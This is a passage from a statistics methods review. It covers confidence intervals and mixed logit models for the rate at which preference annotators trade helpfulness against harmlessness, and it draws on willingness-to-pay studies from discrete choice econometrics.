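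The bootstrap replaces formulas with resampling. The analyst draws many new datasets from the original one, with replacement, estimates the rate in each, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as limits. Daly, Hess and Ortúzar (2023), in *Estimating willingness-to-pay from discrete choice models*, tried this on the choices of 388 Swiss travellers who each picked between two train routes nine times. They valued an hour of travel time in Swiss francs, first for all the travellers and then for the first 100 and the first 50, using 200 bootstrap samples each time. The delta intervals below follow from their standard errors:

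| Travellers | Estimate | Delta interval | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 388 | 27.2 | 20.7 to 33.7 | 22.4 to 34.8 |
| 100 | 23.4 | 13.0 to 33.9 | 15.5 to 40.5 |
| 50 | 34.2 | 7.0 to 61.4 | 17.5 to 95.0 |

The two methods nearly agree in the full sample. With 50 travellers, the bootstrap interval is much more lopsided. It is also fragile, because in four of the 200 resamples (2%) the cost weight had the wrong sign and produced a large negative value of time. If this had happened in 2.5% of the resamples, the lower limit would have turned negative.

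Krinsky-Robb simulation is similar to the bootstrap but faster, because it doesn't refit the model. The analyst draws thousands of pairs of weights from a normal distribution with the estimated means, variances and covariance, then divides one weight in each pair by the other to get an exchange rate. Percentiles of these rates give the confidence interval.

A Bayesian analysis also produces a large set of simulated rates, drawn from a posterior distribution that combines the labels with a prior. If the prior is flat, the draws are approximately the same as Krinsky and Robb's. The median of these draws is a sensible point estimate because it exists even when the mean doesn't. In the invented example, the posterior median is about 2.0. With the larger standard error and a prior that rules out negative helpfulness weights, it is about 1.9. Because the two medians are so close, reporting only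 the median would hide that the second dataset constrains the upper end of the rate much less.

For the example, the methods with a simple formula or approximation give these 95% intervals:

| Method | SE(bH) = 0.12 | SE(bH) = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.63 to 3.37 | −0.05 to 4.05 |
| Delta on the log of R | 1.01 to 3.97 | 0.72 to 5.56 |
| Fieller | 1.08 to 7.31 | below −8.4 or above 0.95 |
| Krinsky-Robb percentiles | 1.0 to 6.3 | −7 to 13 |
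| Posterior, flat prior, bH above zero | 1.1 to 6.3 | 0.9 to 14 |

In the left column, the simulation methods give intervals close to Fieller's. In the right column, about 5% of the Krinsky-Robb draws have a negative helpfulness weight, and the percentile interval fails. Sorting the rates from lowest to highest puts −10 and +10 at opposite ends, although they describe nearly the same annotators. The resulting interval includes rates around zero that are inconsistent with the labels and excludes extreme rates that are consistent with them. Bootstrap percentiles fail for the same reason. The prior in the last row prevents this, but the upper limit of 14 depends as much on the prior as on the labels. A flat prior on the weight gives very little probability to values just above zero, and a prior with more probability there would give a higher limit.

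### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Researchers can check a method's coverage by simulating choices from a known rate and counting how often the interval contains that rate. Gatta and colleagues simulated people who each made 16 choices between two options, which differed in price and two other attributes. They set the price weight to −1, −0.5 or −0.25 and the number of people to 10, 25 or 50, and generated 1,000 datasets for each combination. The table gives coverage as a percentage, which should be 95 for a 95% interval. The results are for the willingness to pay for one attribute and are ordered by the t-ratio of the price weight, which is the denominator of willingness to pay.

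| t-ratio of the denominator | Delta | Fieller | Profile likelihood | Bootstrap percentiles | Krinsky-Robb percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 89.7 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| 3.5 | 93.0 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| 5.0 | 93.7 | 94.4 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| 8.6 | 95.3 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 94.5 |
| 10.9 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.2 |

With 1,000 datasets, coverage could easily differ from 95% by up to about 1.4 points by chance, so only the first two rows show clear failures. In those rows, coverage is too low for the delta method and slightly too high for the percentile methods.

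However, total coverage makes the delta method look better than it is, because its misses can fall mostly on one side. A good interval should miss on each side about 2.5% of the time. At a t-ratio of 5.0, the true value lay above the delta interval in 6.3% of the datasets and never below it. At 8.6, the figures were still 3.6% and 1.1%. They evened out only at 10.9, at 1.9% and 1.8%. Delta intervals for the exchange rate would therefore tend to understate how much helpfulness annotators might give up for harmlessness. Fieller intervals have better coverage but are wider. At a t-ratio of 2.2, the typical Fieller interval was three times as long as the typical delta interval.

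Gatta and colleagues also tried a studentised bootstrap, which divides the error in each resample by that resample's own delta standard error. At a t-ratio of 2.2, its intervals covered the true value only about 70% of the time, although statisticians like the method for its good theoretical properties in large samples.

An earlier simulation study had results more favorable to the delta method. Hole (2007), in *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay*, compared the delta, Fieller, Krinsky-Robb and bootstrap methods and found all four reasonably accurate in most scenarios. The delta method did best with well-behaved data, and the bootstrap did better with noisy data and with models that left something out. Gatta and colleagues, who based their design on Hole's, didn't find that advantage for the bootstrap, but their simulated people had the same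 preferences and different amounts of noise, while Hole's had different preferences that the model ignored. When one group's weights in Gatta and colleagues' simulation were four times as large as the other's, coverage was 92.0% for the delta method, 93.9% for Fieller's and 93.3% for bootstrap percentiles. Annotators surely differ in both preferences and noise, so neither study establishes which method would work best on preference data.

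Schweder and Hjort cite similar evidence from macroeconomics, where Staiger, Stock and Watson used Fieller's method to estimate the rate of unemployment at which inflation is stable. In their simulations, Fieller's method performed much better than the delta method.

### The dispute over Krinsky-Robb standard errors

Economists disagree sharply about how to calculate the standard error of a ratio. Popular software packages use different methods, so the disagreement matters to anyone who uses one to estimate an exchange rate.

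Daly and colleagues argue that the delta method gives the correct large-sample standard error for the estimated ratio, because the ratio is itself a maximum likelihood estimate. Estimating the ratio directly as a parameter gives the same standard error. The usual objection is that the delta method only approximates the standard error, and that a ratio of two normal variables has no standard deviation to approximate. Daly and colleagues reply that the estimated weights are only approximately normal, in large samples and close to the true values, and that maximum likelihood theory doesn't describe the far tails. Krinsky-Robb draws, however, come from an exactly normal distribution, so the ratio of the draws has no standard deviation. Daly and colleagues therefore say that analysts must not use the draws to calculate standard errors of ratios, though percentiles of the draws are acceptable for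 confidence intervals.

*Constructing Krinsky and Robb Confidence Interval for Mean and Median WTP*, a note on the statistics package Stata, calls simulation "the best and widely used approach". It advises against the delta method and the bootstrap because willingness to pay is a nonlinear function of the weights. The willingness-to-pay function in Helveston's logitr prints a standard error calculated from Krinsky-Robb draws.

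The choice between the delta and Krinsky-Robb methods hardly matters when the data are precise. Helveston's example uses 2,412 yogurt purchases, and the price weight has a t-ratio of 15. The estimated value of the Yoplait brand over Dannon is $2.00, with a Krinsky-Robb standard error of 0.143. Applying the delta formula to Helveston's printed covariances gives 0.142.

Daly and colleagues are right about standard errors when the denominator is weak. Any finite set of draws has a standard deviation, but a few extreme draws determine it, so it changes with the random seed and tends to grow with the number of draws. At a denominator t-ratio of 2.2, Gatta and colleagues found that intervals based on percentiles of the draws had a median length of 15, while intervals based on the standard deviation of the same kind of draws had a median length of 151. An analyst who uses logitr to estimate R should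 check the t-ratio of the helpfulness weight before trusting the printed standard error.

But a correct large-sample standard error doesn't guarantee a good interval in a small sample, as Daly and colleagues say. They would accept delta intervals when the t-ratios are around 6 or 8, and suggest profile likelihood or the bootstrap when the estimates are less precise. They also object to Fieller's method because it assumes exact normality. That objection is reasonable in principle, but the delta interval relies on a stronger assumption, that the ratio is normal as well, and in simulations by Gatta and colleagues, Fieller's intervals had close to 95% coverage with as few as 160 choices.

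Hess adds that Krinsky-Robb intervals depend on how the analyst writes the model. In the invented example, drawing the two weights and dividing one by the other gives an interval of 1.0 to 6.3. Estimating the rate directly and drawing from a normal distribution around that estimate would instead reproduce the delta interval, 0.63 to 3.37.

Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay from discrete choice*, propose forcing the denominator to have the right sign. For the exchange rate, this would mean writing the helpfulness weight as exp(γ) and estimating γ, so that the weight is always positive. Daly and colleagues tested the idea on their Swiss travellers. With all 388 travellers, the results matched the ordinary model's. With 100, the ordinary cost weight had the right sign in every bootstrap sample, yet the exponential form raised the upper limit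 of the interval from 40 francs an hour to 441. Daly and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems with the exponential form, which probably made the software settle on slightly worse solutions. With 50 travellers, the ordinary weight had the wrong sign in four samples. In those samples the transformed weight shrank towards zero and the value of time became very large, which raised the upper limit from 95 francs to 3,176. Daly and colleagues also argue that a weight with the wrong sign is informative, because it can point to a problem in the data. If the helpfulness weight estimated from preference labels came out negative, the analyst should likewise look for an omitted quality or a misread instruction before constraining it.

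### Labels that share an annotator or a prompt

All these intervals use the variances and covariance of the two weights, which ordinary logit software calculates as if every label were independent. Preference labels are seldom independent. One annotator may dislike refusals and penalise them in every pair. An error in rating one response affects every label that involves that response. The 36 pairs from one of OpenAI's nine-way rankings all reflect one person's reading of the same nine texts.

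Suppose the example's 370 or so labels came from 37 annotators who labelled ten pairs each, and that the influence of each label on the estimates has a correlation of 0.1 with that of the same annotator's other labels. The variances are then too small by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9,

and the standard errors by a factor of 1.38. The t-ratio of the helpfulness weight falls from 2.5 to 1.8, and Fieller's set changes from 1.08 to 7.31 into everything below −16 or above 0.81. The apparent upper limit came from counting the same annotators' opinions ten times over.

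Recruiting more annotators is much more effective than collecting more labels from the same people, which doesn't help much. If the 37 annotators labelled 100 pairs each, the 3,700 labels would contain about as much information as 340 independent ones (a factor of 10.9).

The standard correction is a clustered covariance matrix. For each label, the analyst multiplies the prediction error (1 or 0 for the actual choice, minus the predicted probability) by the differences in the ratings. These products measure how strongly the label influences the estimate of each weight. The ordinary formula treats the products as independent across labels. The clustered formula first adds up the products from each annotator, so that a consistent bias accumulates instead of averaging out. To allow for shared prompts as well, the analyst calculates one covariance matrix clustered by annotator and another clustered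 by prompt, adds them, and subtracts a third that clusters only labels sharing both. The analyst can then use the result in the delta method or Fieller's method without further changes.

When each person contributes several choices, Daly and colleagues advise bootstrapping by resampling individuals with all their choices. For preference data, this means resampling whole annotators, and prompts too if several annotators labelled the same ones. Profile likelihood is harder to adapt because its threshold for a 95% interval, a drop of 1.92 in log-likelihood, assumes independent labels.

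The Swiss data give some idea of how large the correction can be. Daly and colleagues report both ordinary standard errors and robust ones, which allow for some kinds of error in the model. The robust standard error for the value of travel time was nearly twice the ordinary one (0.056 against 0.028 francs per minute). They don't report how much of the increase comes from repeated choices by the same traveller.

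With only 40 annotators, about as many as OpenAI used, standard errors clustered by annotator tend to be somewhat too small, and using a critical value of 2.02 instead of 1.96 corrects only part of this. If a public dataset omits the annotators' identities, an outside analyst can cluster only by prompt and should treat the resulting interval as too narrow. The coverage figures in the simulations are also a best case, since Gatta and colleagues drew the noise in each choice independently.

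### Choosing a method

The simplest rule is to use Fieller's method with a covariance matrix clustered by annotator and prompt. It needs only the two weights, their variances and their covariance, and it gives the same answer for either numeraire. Nothing is lost when the data are precise, because the delta interval then converges to the same limits. If the example had more independent labels and the same estimates, the two intervals would be:

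| Pairs | t-ratio of bH | Delta | Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 2.5 | 0.63 to 3.37 | 1.08 to 7.31 |
| 1,480 | 5.0 | 1.31 to 2.69 | 1.46 to 3.04 |
| 3,700 | 7.9 | 1.57 to 2.43 | 1.63 to 2.55 |

A delta-method interval is an acceptable approximation when the clustered t-ratio of the helpfulness weight is above about 8. Between 2 and 8, the analyst should report Fieller's interval and compare it with the percentile interval from a bootstrap that resamples annotators. If the two differ much, there are probably too few annotators for the normal approximation, and the wider interval is safer to report.

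When the estimated helpfulness weight is less than 2 standard errors from zero, percentile intervals for the exchange rate are unreliable, and any finite interval depends on an extra assumption. The analyst should then report the lower limit of Fieller's set, along with the interval for the inverse rate, harmlessness points per point of helpfulness. That interval is finite as long as the harmlessness weight is clearly different from zero.

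## Estimating the rate directly as a parameter: willingness-to-pay space

An analyst can also build the exchange rate into the model instead of dividing one weight by the other afterwards. Since bS equals bH × R, the logit formula has an equivalent form,

log-odds of choosing A over B = bH × (helpfulness difference + R × harmlessness difference),

in which the software estimates bH and R rather than bH and bS. The bracket expresses A's whole lead over B in points of helpfulness, and bH turns those points into log-odds. In the earlier conflict pair, A leads by two points on helpfulness and trails by two on harmlessness. With R at 2, the bracket is 2 − 4 = −2, and multiplying by 0.30 gives −0.6, the same log-odds as before.

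Economists call this form willingness-to-pay (WTP) space, because the estimated parameters are sums of money when price replaces helpfulness, and they call the ordinary form preference space. Scarpa, Thiene and Train (2006), in *Utility in WTP space*, trace the idea to Cameron and James's work in the 1980s on surveys that ask people whether they would pay a given amount. Train and Weeks (2005), in *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to-Pay Space*, extended it to choices among several products by people with different tastes. Many later studies treat the two spaces as competing models. In November 2026, Hess set out the conditions under which they are the same model.

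### One set of weights for all annotators

If all annotators share the same two weights, the two forms are the same model. For any pair of weights with nonzero bH, exactly one combination of bH and R gives every label the same probability as those weights do. The maximum likelihood is therefore identical, and the estimates correspond. In the invented example, they are 0.30 and 0.60 in preference space, and 0.30 and 2 in WTP space. Hess shows that the standard errors match too. In the example, the standard error of R is 0.70 in WTP space, the same value the delta method gives in preference space. Robust standard errors also match.

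So estimating the rate directly does not fix a weak denominator, and may even hide it. The software would print a rate of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.70, which does not indicate that rates as high as 7 are compatible with the labels. The warning sign is the correlation of −0.79 between the estimates of bH and R. It arises because samples that give a low helpfulness weight also give a high rate.

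The printed t-ratio can mislead as well. A rate of zero and a harmlessness weight of zero both mean that annotators don't care about harmlessness, but the t-ratio for testing this is 2.9 in WTP space (2 / 0.70) and 4.0 in preference space (0.60 / 0.15). A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the model's fit with and without harmlessness, gives the same result in both spaces.

In WTP space, the software still estimates bH outside the bracket, although the helpfulness difference inside the bracket has a coefficient of 1. Some applied papers describe WTP space as fixing the price weight at one, which Hess calls a misreading.

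### A harder function to maximise

The ordinary log-likelihood is globally concave (it curves downwards everywhere), so software can climb to its peak from any starting point. In WTP space, the log-likelihood isn't globally concave, because bH multiplies R. It still has a unique peak if the ordinary estimates exist and the estimate of bH isn't zero, but it also has saddle points at bH = 0, where the surface is flat but not at a peak.

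Suppose the software starts with a helpfulness weight, bH, of −0.1. To reach 0.30, bH must cross zero. Keeping the harmlessness weight near 0.60 on the way requires a rate of −10 when bH is −0.06, −100 when bH is −0.006, and a large positive number just past zero. Software that moves in small steps can't make that jump. bH may instead approach zero while the rate becomes ever more negative, and the output will then look as if annotators ignored helpfulness, even if they didn't.

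Helveston recommends running the search from several random starting points and keeping the best result, and logitr has a setting for this. With only two weights, it is easier to fit the ordinary model first and start the search at its estimates, here 0.30 and 2. If the two models' log-likelihoods then differ by more than rounding error, one of the searches has failed or the models aren't the same.

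### Groups of annotators with different weights

In WTP space, the analyst can let price sensitivity differ between groups by changing the price term inside the bracket. Hess makes this point to correct Helveston's claim that it cannot differ because "only one scale parameter is estimated".

Suppose crowdworkers place weights of 0.30 on helpfulness and 0.60 on harmlessness, and professional writers place twice as much weight on helpfulness but the same weight on harmlessness. The writers' rate is then 1 instead of 2. An analyst could try to represent the writers in three ways. The last column gives the predicted share of writers who choose a response that is three points more helpful and one point more harmful than its rival. For crowdworkers, that share is 57%.

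| Change for the writers | bH | bS | Rate | Share choosing the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the helpfulness difference inside the bracket | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 77% |
| Double the whole bracket | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2 | 65% |
| Halve R | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 65% |

Only doubling the helpfulness difference describes the writers correctly. Doubling the whole bracket makes them more consistent than crowdworkers but leaves their rate at 2. An analyst who thinks of bH as just a scale parameter is likely to make this mistake. Halving R gives the right rate but makes the writers' choices too noisy. Hess adds that the data can distinguish the correct version from the one with R halved only if both groups' choices are equally noisy. This hardly matters to someone interested in the exchange rate, which is 1 in both versions.

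R is the annotators' rate only if both ratings enter the bracket untransformed. In the earlier example, utility depends on the logarithm of helpfulness and bS/bH is 0.5. Putting the logarithm into the bracket gives an R of 0.5, which is the rate for a response with a helpfulness of 1, the bottom of the scale. Hess solves this by multiplying the logarithm by a reference value. With 4 × ln(H) in the bracket, R becomes 2, the rate for a response with a helpfulness of 4, and the software prints a standard error for it. The fit and the rates at other levels of helpfulness don't change.

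### Weights that vary from person to person

A mixed logit gives each annotator their own weights and estimates how those weights are spread across the population. For a candidate distribution, the software draws many pairs of weights, calculates the probability of all of one annotator's labels under each pair, and averages these probabilities. It repeats this for every annotator, then adjusts the distribution's mean and spread to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

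This requires a record of who gave each label, and preferably many labels per person. Scarpa and colleagues cite the econometrician Paul Ruud's warning that a model in which every weight varies may be unidentified in practice when each person makes only a few choices. With one label per annotator, the data contain very little to distinguish people with unusual values from people who chose carelessly.

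Analysts often simplify by letting the harmlessness weight vary but giving everyone the same helpfulness weight. The rates then have the same kind of distribution as the harmlessness weights, and the two spaces are again equivalent. But differences in how carefully annotators choose then look like differences in their values. Suppose a careful annotator has a helpfulness weight of 0.60 and a harmlessness weight of 1.20, and a more careless one has weights of 0.15 and 0.30, so that both have a rate of 2. If the analyst divides both harmlessness weights by a common helpfulness weight of 0.30, the careful annotator appears to have a rate of 4 and the careless one a rate of 1.

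### Rates without a mean

When both weights vary across annotators, each annotator's rate is a ratio of two random quantities, and the average rate may not exist. If the assumed distribution puts too many annotators near a helpfulness weight of zero, their rates have no finite average, however much data the analyst collects. The *estimate* of a single rate has no mean either, but that is because of sampling error, which becomes harmless as labels accumulate.

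Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, prove that when the weights are independent, the average rate is finite only if the density of the denominator falls to zero as the weight approaches zero. It must fall at least as fast as some positive power of the weight. A normal distribution doesn't meet this criterion, even with its negative half cut off, because its density at zero is still positive. Neither does a uniform distribution that starts at zero. A triangular distribution starting at zero gives a finite mean but an infinite variance. A lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normal, gives a finite mean and variance.

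Simulation can hide the problem, since any finite set of draws has an average. Daly, Hess and Train demonstrated this with the value of an hour's travel time. They fixed the time weight, drew ten million cost weights from each of three distributions, averaged the resulting values, and repeated the exercise ten times:

| Distribution of the cost weight | Does the true mean exist? | Average simulated mean (£ per hour) | Standard deviation across the ten runs | Median (£ per hour) |
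|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, starting at zero | No | 60.23 | 13.92 | 6.00 |
| Triangular, starting at zero | Yes | 8.32 | 0.01 | 6.00 |
| Normal, 5% with the wrong sign | No | 1.88 | 6.57 | 5.60 |

An analyst who ran the normal case once might well get a believable figure for a mean that doesn't exist. Discarding the most extreme 1% of the draws steadies the simulated mean at 7.24 but only hides the problem. The variance then depends on how much the analyst discards, falling from 1,955 with 1% of the draws removed to 171 with 10% removed. The medians barely moved between runs, so the median, reported with percentiles to show the spread, is a safer summary of annotators' rates too.

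Estimating each annotator's two weights from that person's labels and dividing one by the other does not solve the problem. Each estimate is an average over the weights the person might plausibly have, so the ratios usually vary less across annotators than the real rates do.

### Putting the distribution on the rate itself

In WTP space, the analyst chooses distributions for bH and R instead of bH and bS. If R is normal or lognormal, its mean and variance exist by construction, even if some annotators have a helpfulness weight close to zero. This is an advantage, but it comes from a different assumption about how annotators' weights are distributed. With a normal R and a lognormal bH, for instance, the harmlessness weight is the product of a normal and a lognormal variable, a distribution that hardly anyone would choose in preference space.

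Train and Weeks compared the two approaches on 500 people who each chose between three cars 15 times. Some cars were electric, and the researchers varied their range. The model with independent weights in preference space implied that 10% of people would pay over $20,000 for another 100 miles of range. The share was 1.7% with independent valuations in WTP space, but the preference-space model fitted the choices better.

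Scarpa and colleagues analysed 9,221 day trips that 858 members of the Italian Alpine Club took to 18 mountain areas. WTP space again gave less extreme valuations. When the researchers allowed correlations, the preference-space model implied that the top 5% of visitors would pay at least €1.41 for one more percentage point of easy trails, while the WTP-space model implied at least €0.60. This time the WTP-space model also fitted better, so plausibility and fit did not conflict.

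The table shows the log-likelihoods, where values closer to zero mean a better fit:

| Study | Correlations | Preference space | WTP space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and Weeks | None | −6,298 | −6,362 |
| Train and Weeks | Estimated | −6,178 | −6,228 |
| Scarpa and colleagues | None | −20,774 | −20,471 |
| Scarpa and colleagues | Estimated | −20,384 | −20,326 |

Estimating the correlations narrows the gap between the spaces from 64 to 50 for the cars and from 303 to 58 for the mountain trips. Much of the apparent advantage of one space on the mountain data therefore came from assuming independence. The remaining gaps arise because the distributions still differ in shape.

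The wider literature is also split. Hess lists four studies in which preference space fits better and four in which WTP space does. In one of the latter, by Rose and Masiero, only the WTP-space models let cost sensitivity vary between people, so the comparison was uneven. Hess reports that *Heterogeneity distributions of willingness-to-pay in choice models* (Sonnier, Ainslie and Otter, 2007) found mixed results on the data used for fitting, but better predictions of new choices in WTP space. He attributes all these differences to the distributions the researchers chose. A model that assumes normal valuations will fit well when people's valuations are close to normal, but that fit is not evidence of how annotators' rates are distributed.

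None of these studies applies WTP space to judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and their argument about plausibility doesn't carry over easily. Few people could pay $20,000 for a longer driving range, so a model that implies many would do so is suspect. But annotators have no budget to limit their rates. Someone who almost never accepts a more harmful response has a very high rate, and there may be many such people. A distribution with thin tails would make the results look tidier by assuming that few of them exist.

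### What independence assumes

Analysts often treat the random quantities in a mixed logit as independent, if only because some software does so by default. This assumption means different things in preference space and willingness-to-pay space, so it is not a neutral choice.

Suppose half the annotators have a helpfulness weight of 0.2 and half have 0.4. One analyst assumes that the harmlessness weight is 0.4 or 0.8, independently of the helpfulness weight. Another assumes that the rate is 1 or 3, also independently. All the possibilities are equally likely:

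| Assumption | Annotators with bH = 0.2 | Annotators with bH = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent weights | bS of 0.4 or 0.8, so R is 2 or 4 | bS of 0.4 or 0.8, so R is 1 or 2 |
| Independent rates | R of 1 or 3, so bS is 0.2 or 0.6 | R of 1 or 3, so bS is 0.4 or 1.2 |

With independent weights, annotators who respond more to helpfulness have an average rate of 1.5, compared with 3 for those who respond less. With independent rates, the annotators who respond more to helpfulness have an average harmlessness weight of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the others.

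Hess gives general formulas for these hidden correlations. If bH and R are independent, the correlation between the two weights across annotators is

mean(R) × SD(bH) / √[SD(bH)² × SD(R)² + mean(bH)² × SD(R)² + mean(R)² × SD(bH)²],

where SD stands for the standard deviation. If bH has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and R has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.67. If everyone had the same rate, it would be 1, and annotators would differ only in how consistently they chose. For independent lognormal weights, the logarithm of the rate has a negative correlation with the logarithm of bH. It is −0.71 when the logarithms of the two weights are equally spread.

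The better assumption depends on how annotators differ. Careful annotators respond more strongly to both qualities than careless ones, so the two weights rise and fall together across annotators. Of the two assumptions, only independent rates allow for this. But some annotators may care mainly about safety and others about getting the task done, and neither assumption allows for the negative correlation between weights that this would tend to produce.

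Estimating the correlation avoids the choice, but the result is hard to interpret. Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that the correlation combines every reason why the weights might move together or apart. A correlation of 0.3 between annotators' weights could come from large differences in care that opposing values partly offset, or from modest differences in care alone. No version of the model can separate these explanations. Hess and Train also reject the idea that WTP space is free of scale, because differences in care cancel out of R but remain in bH.

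They suggest first fitting the model without correlations, then using the results as starting values for the full model. They don't insist that the full model is always necessary. Keane and Wasi compared models on ten datasets and found that the best-fitting restrictions differed between datasets, so an analyst has to test them.

### When the two spaces agree exactly

Two kinds of model with varying weights are equivalent in both spaces. One is the latent class model, in which annotators belong to a small number of unobserved classes. Everyone in a class shares the same weights, so the result for fixed weights applies to each class. A class with weights of 0.40 and 0.20 in preference space has a helpfulness weight of 0.40 and a rate of 0.5 in WTP space. The share of annotators in each class and the likelihood stay the same. If the two fits differ, at least one search has stopped at a local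 maximum of the likelihood, which Hess says is common with these models.

The equivalence no longer holds when the analyst constrains a parameter to be equal across classes. If all classes have the same harmlessness weight, their rates can still differ, in inverse proportion to their helpfulness weights. If they have the same rate, they differ only in consistency, and the analyst can use this restriction to test whether the classes trade the two qualities differently.

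The other case is a mixed logit with lognormal weights and a freely estimated correlation. Taking logarithms turns the product bS = bH × R into a sum:

ln(bS) = ln(bH) + ln(R).

If ln(bH) and ln(R) are jointly normal, so are ln(bH) and ln(bS), and every combination of spreads and correlation in one space corresponds to exactly one in the other. For example, if ln(bH) and ln(bS) each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their correlation is +0.5, then for the same annotators ln(R) also has a standard deviation of 0.5, and its correlation with ln(bH) is −0.5.

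Assuming independence would be wrong for these annotators in either space. It would set the correlation between the logarithms of the weights to 0 in preference space and, with the spreads unchanged, to 0.71 in WTP space. The error matters most for annotators with high rates. If the median rate is 2, the top 5% of annotators have rates above 4.6. Setting the correlation between the weights to zero without changing their spreads would raise that threshold to 6.4.

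### Annotators who ignore helpfulness

Both equivalences hold only if every annotator's helpfulness weight is nonzero. Preference space can represent a class of annotators who ignore helpfulness, with weights of, say, 0 on helpfulness and 0.60 on harmlessness, but WTP space can't. Setting bH to zero in WTP space also removes harmlessness from the formula, so the model would describe people who choose at random.

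The software can approximate a class that ignores helpfulness by combining a tiny helpfulness weight, bH, with a huge rate, R. With a bH of 0.001 and an R of 600, the harmlessness weight is still 0.60, and even a four-point lead on helpfulness changes the log-odds by only 0.004. The model would predict this class's choices well, but if the class contained 10% of annotators, it would add 60 to the group's average rate. With a bH of 0.0005 and an R of 1,200, it would add 120, and the predicted choices would hardly change because the harmlessness weight would still be 0.60.

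A lognormal distribution cannot represent these annotators in either space, because it makes every helpfulness weight positive. Fitting their data stretches the distribution's tail towards zero, which distorts the estimated rates of everyone else. Making harmlessness the numeraire would instead cause the same problem with any annotators who ignore harmlessness.

The more direct solution is to fit a preference-space model with a separate class whose helpfulness weight is fixed at zero. This lets the analyst report the share of annotators in that class alongside the rates of the others. The analyst can still report a median for the whole group by treating the rate of anyone who ignores helpfulness as higher than any finite number, provided that these annotators make up less than half of the group.

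## Whether annotators share one exchange rate

Suppose half the annotators are task-focused, with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness, and half are cautious, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. A task-focused annotator would give up half a point of helpfulness for one point of harmlessness, and a cautious annotator would give up four points. The average of these two rates is 2.25. But an analyst who averages the weights first gets 0.60 for helpfulness and 0.65 for harmlessness, which gives a rate of 1.08.

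The two answers differ because dividing the average weights gives each annotator influence in proportion to their helpfulness weight:

(1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4) / (1 + 0.2) = 1.08.

Task-focused annotators respond five times as decisively to helpfulness, so their rate counts five times as much.

### What a pooled estimate measures

Most analysts would calculate neither average. They would fit one logit model to everybody's labels, which gives a third answer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, prove that when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled weights are proportional to

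average over annotators of w × (that annotator's weights),

where w is the average of p × (1 − p) over the pairs, and p is the annotator's probability of choosing one of the two responses. This product is largest at even odds and close to zero when the annotator is almost certain, so pooling discounts people who choose decisively. If the helpfulness and harmlessness differences are independent and have a variance of 1, w is about 0.20 for the task-focused annotators and 0.22 for the cautious ones, and the pooled rate is 1.13.

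Now suppose the task-focused annotators start reading more carefully, so that both their weights double to 2 and 1. Their rate is still 0.5, but two of the three summaries change:

| Summary | Original weights | Task-focused annotators twice as consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two rates | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Ratio of the average weights | 1.08 | 0.82 |
| One logit model for everyone | 1.13 | 0.97 |

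The pooled rate also depends on the response pairs. With the original weights, doubling the differences between responses would raise the rate from 1.13 to 1.17. Larger differences make the task-focused annotators' choices more predictable, which reduces their influence on the rate. Two datasets can therefore give different rates even if the same people labelled both.

Aouad and colleagues treat the average weights as the right target because they represent the population's average utility. This is reasonable if a developer wants to maximise total satisfaction. But a logit model measures each person's utility relative to the noise in that person's choices, so averaging these utilities gives careful readers more influence than careless ones. A developer who wants each annotator to count equally should report the distribution of rates instead.

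Pooling can also go wrong when a minority feels strongly. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 90% of people slightly prefer one response, giving it a utility of 1 against 0.5 for the other, while the remaining 10% find it offensive and give it −10 against 0.5. Its average utility is −0.1, lower than the other response's 0.5, yet it would win about 56% of pairwise choices because an offended annotator still casts only one vote. Aouad and colleagues write that the logit model ignores the most decisive people. This overstates the problem, since in their formula w shrinks as the weights grow, but the product of w and the weights levels off above zero. An annotator who cares enormously about harm therefore still has some influence on the pooled rate, though it is limited.

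The sign estimator that gives their paper its title picks the weights that correctly predict as many labels as possible, without fitting the choice probabilities. If people's weights are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority choice in every pair agrees with the average weights, and the method recovers the direction of those weights. R depends only on the direction, because the scale cancels. In the example, the labels would split evenly at 1.08 points of helpfulness per point of harmlessness, which is exactly the ratio of the average weights. But no annotator is indifferent at that rate. If the safer response is one point more harmless and the other is 1.08 points more helpful, 36% of the task-focused annotators and 64% of the cautious ones would choose the safer response.

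Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on digital twins, which are simulated people calibrated to real users. Compared with the usual method, it reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8%. The method has two drawbacks for estimating R. Halving the error takes about eight times as many labels, rather than the usual four times. The symmetry it assumes is also doubtful when most annotators care moderately about harm and a few care enormously, as in the example of the offended minority.

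### What anonymous labels hide

Before choosing a summary, an analyst needs to know whether annotators differ. Suppose 70% of annotators choose the safer response in a conflict pair. Every annotator might choose it 70% of the time, or 70% of them might always choose it and 30% never. Or 40% might always choose it while the other 60% have no preference and choose at random.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices cannot separate these possibilities, however many labels there are. They code a choice of the safer response as +1 and a choice of the other as −1, and define three quantities for each pair:

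- μ is the average label, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- τ is lasting disagreement. Each annotator has an average label, which they would approach if they judged the pair many times, and τ is the variance of those averages across annotators.
- α is the share of judgments in which the annotator has no preference.

The labels identify only μ. They are consistent with any combination of τ and α that satisfies α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². If μ is 0.4, up to 60% of the judgments could reflect indifference (α), and lasting disagreement (τ) could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

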